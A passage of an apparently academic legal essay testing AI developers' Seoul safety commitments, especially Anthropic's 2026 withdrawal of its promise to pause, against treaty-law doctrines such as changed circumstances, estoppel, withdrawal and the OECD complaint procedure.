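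A clause that let a company relax its safeguards merely to avoid falling behind competitors would be different, because Paragraph IV has no exception for competition and "risk" cannot be read to include one. Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to such a clause, since it did not require the company to find that overall risk would stay the same. But the company's stated reason was that some safeguards do little good unless everyone adopts them, which is an argument about risk, not market share.

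Defenders of these clauses can also point to Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, one of the models for the Seoul Commitments. It already allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and the Seoul drafters could have known about this exception. But the exception was much narrower than the later clauses and required consultation with governments. The drafters also left it out of paragraph IV, which suggests that they did not want it in the common text.

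The clauses are best understood as parallel reservations rather than an agreed reading of the Seoul commitments, though a company could defend some of them as its own reading of "risk". They are public, which helps the case for an agreed reading, but they come from only a few of the twenty signatories and differ in what triggers them and what they allow. No company presented its clause as an interpretation of paragraph IV. Each reserved some freedom for itself, much as the two officials on the Chobe recorded their disagreement and carried on.

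A company can also write such a clause without ever using it. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard and met every condition it had set, a judge would have to decide whether its assessment of the added risk was honest. The clause would give OpenAI no defence if it relaxed the safeguard without announcing it, because that would break its own framework.

### The silence of the host governments

If neither the British nor the South Korean government ever objected to the missing frameworks or the clauses about rivals, a company might argue that both governments had accepted its conduct. But they cannot release the company from promises it made to the public.

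Governments' silence could matter for the narrower promise to share sensitive information with them, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction. The map of Preah Vihear met that condition because the French authorities had sent it directly to a government whose frontier was at stake. Publishing a framework on a company's website does not call for a government to respond. If a company wrote to the British government, explained that it read paragraph VII as allowing it to withhold certain test results, and received no answer for years, it would have a stronger case that the government had accepted that reading. Even then the outcome would be uncertain, since Botswana sent South Africa a direct request to accept the survey and still could not prove agreement.

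The UK government's public acts do not show that it approved the companies' later conduct. It has kept all twenty companies on its official list, including those that published nothing, but the list records only who made the commitments. The technology ministry's reply to Computer Weekly about mandatory commitments came in May 2024, before any signatory had missed the deadline, so it cannot be approval of what the companies did later.

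## When changed circumstances excuse a broken pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to stop developing or deploying a model if it could not make the model safe enough. The company said that stopping alone might leave the world less safe if careless rivals carried on. States have long argued similarly that a treaty should no longer bind them because circumstances have changed. International law allows this argument in principle, but it very rarely succeeds.

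### The conditions in Article 62

Lawyers call the plea *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing as they are". Any government that regrets a treaty can find something that has changed since it signed, so the drafters of the Vienna Convention worded Article 62 as a prohibition with a narrow exception. In the official British text, published by the country's foreign ministry, FCDO (1980), a party may rely on changed circumstances only if it meets all of these conditions:

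1. A fundamental change has occurred in the circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty.
2. The parties did not foresee the change.
3. The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
4. The change radically transforms the extent of the duties they still have to perform.
5. The party relying on the change did not cause it by breaking the treaty, or another international obligation that it owed to a fellow party.

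A party that meets all the conditions for pleading changed circumstances may end, withdraw from or suspend a treaty, unless the treaty establishes a boundary.

The second condition depends on what the parties actually foresaw, rather than what they could have foreseen. The difference is smaller in practice, because a judge cannot know directly what negotiators were thinking. If a change was easy to foresee when the parties signed, the judge will want a good reason to believe that they missed it.

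### Two failed pleas and one that succeeded

Britain and Iceland settled a fishing dispute in 1961. Britain accepted Iceland's twelve-mile fishing zone, and Iceland agreed that either country could take a dispute over any further extension to the International Court of Justice. Ten years later Iceland announced it would claim fifty miles. When Britain went to the Court, Iceland refused to take part, but wrote that circumstances had changed because of increasingly heavy fishing around its coasts.

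In its 1973 *Fisheries Jurisdiction* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that changed circumstances excuse a party only if they make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The only duty at issue was to let the Court decide the dispute. Heavier fishing had not altered that duty, because Britain and Iceland were having exactly the kind of dispute they had planned for.

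Hungary had more changes to cite. In 1977, under communist rule, it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work on its part in 1989, after protests about environmental damage, and declared the treaty over in May 1992. By then communism had fallen in both countries, the project looked less profitable, and scientists knew more about the ecological risks.

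The Court rejected each of these points in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). It found that the two countries' political systems had not been an essential basis of their consent to a treaty about power, flooding and navigation. Lower profits did not radically transform the work that remained. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty's articles allowed the countries to adapt to it. The Court added that the stability of treaties requires judges to accept the plea only in "exceptional cases".

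A plea of changed circumstances succeeded in a dispute over the duty on imported wine. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war, the European Community suspended the trade preferences it had granted under a 1980 cooperation agreement. Racke, a German importer, had to pay the higher duty and argued that the suspension broke international law. In 1998 the EU's highest court upheld the suspension. It reasoned that the agreement had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry it out throughout the country. The court did not require performance to be impossible. It saw no point in continuing to grant preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up.

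*Racke* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests, because the judges asked only whether the Community's governments had made a manifest error. But it does suggest what an exceptional case looks like. The change had already happened and had removed the reason for performing the duty, whereas Hungary could still have built its dams for much the same reasons as before.

### Other ways out

A party that cannot meet the conditions of Article 62 may still be able to leave a treaty lawfully. The simplest way is to follow the treaty's own terms for withdrawal, as Article 54 allows. Article 54 also allows a party to leave at any time if all the parties agree.

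Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. The Seoul Commitments have no withdrawal clause, but their voluntary nature probably implies a right to leave. A company that no longer accepted them could therefore say so publicly and keep to them for another year. This would be an honourable way to leave, though it would hurt the company's reputation.

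Under Article 59, a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either intend the later one to govern or write it so that the two cannot be applied together. A newer text, such as the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, could therefore replace the Seoul Commitments only if all twenty Seoul signatories had joined it intending that result.

Another party's breach can also release a state, and this rule is the closest to the argument about rivals. Under Article 60 the breach must be material, meaning that a party has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty with many parties, one party usually cannot leave because another has breached it. It may suspend its duties towards everyone only if the breach radically changes every party's position. Arms control is the standard example, because a state that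 keeps its promise to disarm is in danger once another rearms. In February 2019 the United States suspended a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, citing a Russian missile that it said violated the ban. It left six months later under the treaty's withdrawal clause.

An AI company would have a weaker case than the disarmed state. Only a signatory can breach the Seoul Commitments, and some of the rivals that worry American companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, never signed. The eight signatories without a safety framework did break the pledge to publish one, but it would be hard to argue that a missing document from Samsung or Inflection AI radically changed Anthropic's position. The companies also made their main promises to the public, which keeps its claim on each company even if another breaks its promises.

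The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) covers promises that a state makes alone. Under Principle 10, a state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that has created a legal obligation. A judge deciding whether a revocation is arbitrary considers any terms in the declaration on revocation, how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. Unlike the test in Article 62, this test is a matter of degree, so a modest change can count if the declaration allowed for revision and few people relied on it. The principle comes from the *Nuclear Tests* cases, where the Court refused to read France's statements as leaving it an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

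Under Articles 65 and 67, a party that relies on changed circumstances or another party's breach to leave a treaty must tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the Danube treaty, and the Court held that the notice had no effect. The judges in *Racke* did not regard the detailed steps in Article 65 as part of customary law, and noted that the Community had warned of its measures in advance.

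The duty to give notice extends to promises that a state makes alone. In April 1984, the United States announced that it no longer accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later. The Court held the United States to the six months' notice promised in its earlier declaration, and added that good faith requires reasonable notice even when a declaration sets no period.

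### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compared the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They quote an earlier description of the policy, in which Anthropic promised the public that it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The new version does not contain that language.

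| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model for which Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model | Anthropic commits to it for more dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A single, higher threshold: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The argument for safety is a recommendation for the industry |
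| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
| Reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals that are not hard commitments |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic writes of the recommendations for every developer that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

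An appendix on competitors preserves a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the new threshold for automating research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at comparable cost, though not necessarily to delay.

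The appendix contains no commitment to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That is the situation Anthropic says it fears, and the one in which the old promise would have burdened it most.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the commitment. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, goes slightly further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This promise has some value, but the company could keep it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

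### The company's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research at the frontier.

In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties it had met in practice. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. Anthropic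 cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

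Their first reaction to the change was negative. They pointed out that under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, which might have moved governments to solve the collective problem. Releasing the model with a report admitting that a risk is too high would not have that effect. They also worried that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would now weaken them, and argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

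On reflection, Williams and Freund took a more favourable view of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. Anthropic could have left the promise in place and later used its exception for reckless competitors, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

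That is a good argument for candour, but not for releasing a company from its promise. If a company could withdraw a promise because it was likely to break it, the least reliable companies would be the most easily excused.

### Testing the excuse

Anthropic did not cite Article 62 and was not required to. But the article's conditions are a fair test of the company's central claim, that its promise no longer made sense because circumstances had changed.

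The claim is weak because Article 62 applies only to a change that has occurred. Anthropic withdrew its promise in anticipation of a world in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace. It wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", but that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

Regulation has been slow, but that is not much of a change, because the United States had no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models when Anthropic published its first policy in 2023. The company had hoped that governments would act, and they mostly did not, but a disappointed hope is not a change in the circumstances of 2023. The politics did change in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to report safety tests. But Biden had signed that order in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy appeared, so the policy could not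 have depended on it. The argument is a little stronger for the promises companies made at Seoul, when the order was in force, but the order had never required anyone to pause.

Whether Anthropic foresaw the competition matters most, because competition is its main reason for departing from its pledge. There is strong evidence that it did. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on the same day in March 2023, six months before Anthropic's first policy. That policy already included an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, so somebody at the company had thought about what to do if others did not hold back. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had recognised from the beginning that some later safeguards "would likely be difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger and governments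 would help coordinate a response.

By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the competition between AI companies must have been obvious to everyone in the industry. OpenAI and Google had presented new models on consecutive days the week before, and many of the sixteen companies that signed the same text at the summit were direct competitors. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, but it kept the commitment to pause in that document and in two revisions in 2025.

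Anthropic's best reply is that it foresaw a possible race but not how intense it would be, just as a builder might expect steel prices to rise a little but not fourfold. However, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its safeguards only in certain conditions, and a party that writes an exception for part of a risk has normally accepted the rest.

The exceptions support another defence, that the promise was always conditional and Anthropic merely made the condition more visible. Williams and Freund accept that the commitments were "conditional in principle", but add that the company gave the impression of a binding promise to pause and did not correct people who took it that way. Anthropic also changed the policy itself. It used to start from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or it has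 a clear lead.

The missing circumstances were also not an essential basis of the original promise. Anthropic hoped that its example would start a "race to the top", in which other companies adopted similar policies, and to some extent they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within months. But Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on rivals' restraint. In version 3.0, the company describes its earlier commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

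Anthropic has the most to say about the condition that the change must have transformed its duty. A closer race makes a pause more burdensome, but *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* suggests that a heavier burden is not enough. The difficulty of building stronger safeguards does not help either. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, so the promise was meant for the discovery that some of them might be impossible. Keeping it would require Anthropic to stop, which it can still do.

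A better version of the argument follows *Racke*. The purpose of pausing was to make the world safer, and if a pause by one careful company would only let careless ones take the lead, pausing may be as pointless as giving trade preferences to a country at war. The logic is sound, but nobody knows how much a pause by a leading developer would influence governments, customers or other companies. In 1991 the Community could see that Yugoslavia was breaking up, whereas Anthropic was predicting the effect of something no leading developer had tried.

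Nine months later the company provided some evidence against its own prediction. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry needed to slow down, and said Anthropic would take voluntary steps without waiting for others (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows its users' intentions and human values. The company was also moving more than a hundred people from model-building teams to safety work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened.

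Reports differ about what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a delay to release, while Nolan also mentions training. On either account, a leading company unilaterally delayed its next model in the middle of a race. Six weeks is much less than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised, and the company may have felt able to delay because it was ahead. But the decision makes it harder to claim that competition had turned unilateral restraint into something essentially different by February.

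Anthropic meets the last condition, because it did not cause the change by breaking an obligation. Still, it is one of the companies whose speed puts pressure on the others. Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers have broken with it, some arguing that it pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. In the Danube case, the Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity, a separate excuse, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. A company that helps set the pace deserves similar scepticism when it argues that the pace leaves it no choice.

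The excuse fails under Article 62 because Anthropic foresaw the competition, did not make its promise depend on rivals' restraint, and acted before the feared situation had arisen.

### Anthropic's own policy

Failing the test in Article 62 does not mean that Anthropic broke its own policy. A party that leaves a treaty in the way the treaty allows does not need to show that circumstances have changed, and Anthropic had always presented the policy as a document it would revise. The procedure for revising it was similar to the one now in version 3.0, under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

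A commitment still constrains a company that can rewrite it whenever it wishes. The company has to follow the text until it changes it, and changing it in public can draw criticism, as the reaction to version 3.0 showed. But good faith has to limit the power to revise, because otherwise a company could wait until a model has crossed a threshold and then delete the threshold, using its right to amend to avoid its duty to perform.

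The timing of the change was uncomfortable. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a formal case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" to establish with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. In the company's defence, on 10 February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, before the threshold required it to. It also said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If a company is going to change such a rule, it should do so before the rule applies, and preferably more than a few weeks before.

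Principle 10 is a useful guide here, even though the policy was not a binding declaration. The policy's terms favour Anthropic, which had reserved the right to revise it. Reliance counts against the company, because other companies modelled their frameworks on the policy and many people believed the commitment to pause was firm. The claimed change of circumstances adds little to Anthropic's case. The company gave detailed reasons for the revision, kept its existing protections and accepted new reporting duties. On balance, the revision was not arbitrary, but it was a retreat from an important promise. Anthropic acted openly and followed the proper procedure, but the new version took effect on the day it was announced, so nobody outside the company could object before the old promise lapsed.

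### The promise made at Seoul

Anthropic could not revise the Seoul Commitments, so removing the commitment to pause from its own policy does not remove the similar promise in paragraph IV of the Commitments.

The Seoul text itself lets companies' approaches to the three outcomes evolve if the companies publish updates with their reasons. It identifies these approaches as the ones detailed in paragraphs I to VIII. A lenient reader could therefore argue that everything in those paragraphs may evolve, including the promise to stop, as long as the company explains why.

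On that reading, a company could replace "we will not deploy" with "we will deploy and tell you why" and still keep its pledge, so paragraph IV would have no effect. An approach is more naturally read as a way of reaching an outcome, and the first outcome is that companies manage the risks of their models effectively. A company may change its tests, thresholds or safeguards if the new ones serve that outcome, but it cannot use the provision to abandon the outcome when competition makes it expensive.

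The companies reserved the right to adapt because the science of managing risk was developing, which also limits the provision to changes prompted by that science. One of Anthropic's reasons fits well, because it found that pre-set capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected and that tests could not settle whether a model had passed them. That justifies replacing fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement to argue the case for safety, as version 3.0 recommends. The provision does not cover the pace of rivals or the mood in Washington, because neither is a development in the science.

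Anthropic met the procedural half of the provision. It published the new policy, a record of the changes and a long explanation. But the explanation covers only the company's own policy and does not mention Seoul, so readers have to infer whether Anthropic still considers itself committed to paragraph IV. The UK government's list still included Anthropic in June 2026. Without an announcement that the company has withdrawn, a judge should assume the promise stands.

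Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as written, does not satisfy the promise. Paragraph IV asks each company to explain what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to and including not developing or deploying it. Anthropic has published what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low at each threshold, but has reserved the right to do less if others do less. Its Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, a test that paragraph IV does not contain. Anthropic could try to defend this by defining its thresholds in terms of the risk it adds to what rivals already create. But it evidently regards added risk as different from absolute risk, because it has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

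In February 2026, nothing showed that Anthropic had broken the promise in practice, but the question became more pressing in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

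If only future models would cross the threshold, the six-week delay fits the Seoul promise well, since Anthropic is using the time to strengthen its safeguards before going further. Whether it keeps the promise will then depend on what it does in January if the safeguards are still inadequate. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay. Under its own policy, it could go ahead unless it had a clear lead or all its rivals had strong protections, but paragraph IV would require it to wait until it could keep the risks below its thresholds.

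### A promise with an end date

The companies could have avoided some of these difficulties by agreeing in advance when their promises would end. In July 2023, ten months before Seoul, Anthropic and six other American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

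This clause ends the commitments on a condition that others can check, though it leaves some doubt about whose regulations count and what happens if they cover only some of the issues. California's law on safety frameworks, for instance, can hardly release a company from a promise to mark AI-generated images. The fairest reading is that each commitment lasts until a law covering the same issue takes effect, even if the president changes.

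The clause also makes one of Anthropic's reasons for its 2026 policy seem weaker. The White House commitments were meant to fill a gap until the law arrived, so slow regulation was a reason to keep them in force, but in 2026 the company cited it as a reason for promising less. The commitments did not include a promise to pause, so they cannot restore the one Anthropic withdrew. But they show that two months before it published its first policy, the company had already considered how long regulation might take and had agreed to keep its White House promises in the meantime.

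## What a breach amounts to and what can follow

A company that breaks a non-binding pledge without a good excuse does not owe anyone reparation under international law. It still owes an explanation, and governments, customers and investors may respond in ways that harm its interests. The company sometimes also faces legal consequences under domestic law, because a non-binding pledge may still be a public statement that misled people.

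### What good faith requires

Thirty-five countries signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 on the understanding that it did not bind them legally. Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, examined what they had accepted and concluded that when one party breaks such an agreement, the others have no claim to reparation and no remedy in court. He based this on how states behave rather than on the meaning of "non-binding". A rule could let either side end such an agreement at will but still make it pay for any earlier breach, but no government had acted as if that rule existed.

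A party to a non-binding agreement still cannot behave as though it had promised nothing. According to Schachter, the commitment instructs officials within a government to change their practices to fit it. It also entitles the other parties to raise the matter, even if the matter was previously none of their business. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, told the Senate in 1975 that some American undertakings in the Sinai were not binding, but that the United States was not "morally or politically free to act as if they did not exist".

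The same reasoning applies to the Seoul Commitments. A company whose engineers have never heard of its thresholds has already failed to carry out its pledge, even if none of its models has come near one. A company also cannot dismiss questions about its thresholds as prying. Schachter was writing about states that had made promises to each other, and the public made no promises to the companies. But in paragraph VII the companies offered the public an account of how they were carrying out their pledges, so the public may ask for it.

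In 1955 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on its voting rule for questions about South West Africa, which South Africa administered. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht*, the British judge Hersch Lauterpacht (1955) tried to define the least that good faith required of the administering state when the Assembly made a non-binding recommendation. The state did not have to follow the recommendation, but it had to give it "due consideration in good faith" and explain its reasons if it decided against it. A state that persistently ignored recommendations might eventually abuse its discretion and break the law.

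Lauterpacht could base this duty on the UN Charter and on international supervision of the territory, neither of which applies to a company. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the Court added that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist", so good faith cannot make the Seoul Commitments binding. As a moral standard, though, Lauterpacht's minimum is if anything lenient for the companies, because they made these promises themselves, whereas a recommendation comes from somebody else.

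Anthony Aust, a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, wrote in *The Theory and Practice of Informal International Instruments* (1986) that governments generally took memoranda of understanding seriously and that officials did not feel free to ignore them just because they lacked legal force. An AI company rewrites its safety framework alone, whereas a government normally amends a memorandum with the other side's agreement.

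A company acting in good faith would consider its pledge before departing from it and tell the public what it was doing and why, early enough for objections to influence its decision. Anthropic explained candidly and at length why it changed its own policy in February 2026, but it did not mention its promise at Seoul. The signatories that published no framework and offered no reason did not meet even Lauterpacht's minimum.

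### Whether a promise can be half-binding

Describing a pledge like this as partly binding, or as having some legal weight, invites an objection that the French lawyer Prosper Weil raised in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). Weil argued that a rule is either law or not, however vague or precise it is. He feared that if lawyers blurred this distinction, states would be bound by resolutions they had never accepted as law, simply because the UN kept repeating them.

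The Dutch scholar Jan Klabbers reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996). He argued that binding rules can already be vague, contain exceptions or carry mild consequences, so lawyers do not need a weaker kind of law for those purposes. Courts dealing with soft law tend to treat it either as law or as something else. Klabbers also doubted that states could make serious commitments to each other entirely outside the law, which would make many supposedly political agreements treaties.

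The decided cases support Weil. In the whaling case, Japan had to give due regard to non-binding recommendations only because a binding convention required it to cooperate. Lauterpacht also derived a duty to consider recommendations from binding arrangements. In each case a legal rule gave the non-binding text its effect, so the result can be explained without a category of half-law.

The cases count more strongly against Klabbers's second claim. The tribunal found that the South China Sea declaration was not binding, even though the states that made it meant it seriously. The International Law Commission's draft conclusions likewise require an intention to be legally bound. Still, Klabbers is right to ask those who speak of political commitments what difference such commitments make. Schachter's answer was partly practical. By 1977, official and private groups in several countries were monitoring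 whether governments kept the Helsinki promises on human rights, and there were signs that some governments had changed their policies as a result.

Guzman and Meyer note in *International Soft Law* that scholars still disagree about whether soft law is a coherent category. One of their explanations for its use is simple coordination, where everyone gains by doing the same thing and a common text is enough to make them do it. The promise to publish a framework is a little like this, since a shared date and format help everyone. The promise to stop needs much more outside pressure, because a company may gain by breaking it while its rivals keep theirs.

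Anyone judging a pledge should therefore decide separately whether the company broke its word and whether any legal rule attaches a consequence to that. Calling the breach "partly unlawful" confuses the two questions.

### Estoppel and the need for reliance

Estoppel is one rule that can give a non-binding promise legal consequences. It stops a party from going back on a clear statement that another party has relied on to its detriment. Schachter's example was an informal deal on how to divide seats in an international body. A government that had joined the deal and watched others vote in line with it could hardly challenge the election afterwards.

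Bolivia tested the rule in a case against Chile, which had taken Bolivia's coast in a nineteenth-century war. Over the following century, Chilean officials repeatedly said they were willing to discuss giving Bolivia access to the sea. Bolivia went to the International Court of Justice in 2013, arguing that these statements, among other things, had created a duty to negotiate. The court rejected Bolivia's case by twelve votes to three in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018).

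| What estoppel requires | Bolivia's case | The Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement or consistent conduct | Chile said it was willing to negotiate, not that it had to | The promise to publish is clear. The promise to stop is clear only for a company with definite thresholds |
| The party relying on the statement received it | Chile dealt directly with Bolivia | The companies spoke mainly to the public at large |
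| That party acted on it | Bolivia did not show that it had changed its position | Nobody has publicly shown this |
| The reliance harmed that party or benefited the one that made the statement | Bolivia proved neither | The companies gained some reputation, but a claimant would have to link the gain to its own reliance |

Judge ad hoc Yves Daudet sympathised with Bolivia and accepted in his dissent that Chile had been inconsistent over the years, but he agreed that Bolivia had not met the conditions for estoppel (International Court of Justice, 2018). Bolivia also argued that Chile had created legitimate expectations. The Court replied that this idea comes from investment cases under particular treaty clauses, and that general international law contains no such rule. So it would not be enough for the public to say that it had expected the AI companies to keep their word.

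A government that dropped a planned law because of the Seoul pledges would have the best claim to have relied on them. The British technology ministry's reply to Computer Weekly about mandatory commitments does not show that the government gave up a law it would otherwise have passed. A rival developer could also claim reliance if it delayed a model because it believed the other signatories would hold back too. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is not an example, since the company said it was acting without waiting for others.

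Individuals may have given up more by relying on a pledge. An engineer, for example, might have turned down a better-paid job because an employer had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous. American courts sometimes enforce such a promise if the company should have expected people to act on it and injustice would otherwise result. The engineer would still have to prove that they chose the employer because of the pledge, and not because of the work or the salary.

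### Protest, exclusion and unfriendly acts

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law. A broken political promise does not meet this condition, but the other state can still respond with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as cutting voluntary aid or ending informal cooperation. Because retorsion is lawful, a government doesn't have to prove a breach first, although it will look more reasonable if it can.

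The same limit makes sense for companies. A government may not cancel a contract or seize a company's computers just because the company missed a deadline set at the Seoul summit. It may criticise the company, leave it out of the next summit, choose another supplier where procurement law allows, or propose a statute.

Protest is the mildest of these responses and probably the most neglected. Asking a company in writing which reading of a pledge it relies on takes almost no effort, and others can check the answer. Protest also helps to keep the pledge from lapsing. Schachter warned that parties can end a non-binding agreement by ignoring it so widely that they plainly no longer accept it. If nobody objects to the missing safety frameworks, a company will find it easier to say that everyone has abandoned the pledge.

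Exclusion works best when membership has some value and somebody is willing to withdraw it. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, has removed thousands of companies for failing to file progress reports. The British government could at least mark which companies on its list of Seoul signatories have published a framework.

Companies that try to punish each other for breaking a pledge take a bigger legal risk than outsiders do. In September 2026, four subscribers filed a federal suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). The suit may fail, but signatories would invite a similar claim if they jointly refused to do business with one that had broken its pledge. Customers, investors and governments are therefore in a better position to respond.

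### The OECD's complaint procedure

The nearest thing to a working procedure for judging companies against non-binding standards is the one attached to the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines do not bind companies, but the roughly fifty governments that adhere to them must each set up a national contact point to handle complaints. A case normally goes through these steps:

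1. A union, a charity or another party with an interest in the matter files a complaint, usually in the country where the problem arose.
2. The contact point decides whether the issue deserves further examination, ideally within three months. Accepting a case does not mean that the company did anything wrong.
3. It offers mediation, which either side may refuse.
4. It publishes a final statement, which records any agreement or makes recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company observed the Guidelines.
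5. It may check later what the company has done.

Contact points received more than 600 complaints between 2000 and the early 2020s. According to the OECD, roughly a third of the cases they accepted between 2011 and 2019 ended in an agreement. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined 250 complaints from communities and charities over fifteen years in *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015). It found that only 14 per cent had brought any beneficial result and about 1 per cent had directly improved conditions for the victims. The two counts cover different sets of cases, and an agreement may change little in practice.

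A British case about surveillance software shows what the procedure can establish. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained about Gamma International, alleging that Bahrain had used its FinFisher program to spy on activists. Gamma would not say who its customers were, and mediation failed. In its final statement, published in February 2015, the British contact point said it could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. But it found that the company had fallen short of the Guidelines, because it had no adequate human rights policy and did not properly check how customers might use its product.

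Outsiders judging AI companies will often be in the same position. They can easily establish that a company has no framework or threshold, but they may never learn whether a model exceeded a threshold in a secret test.

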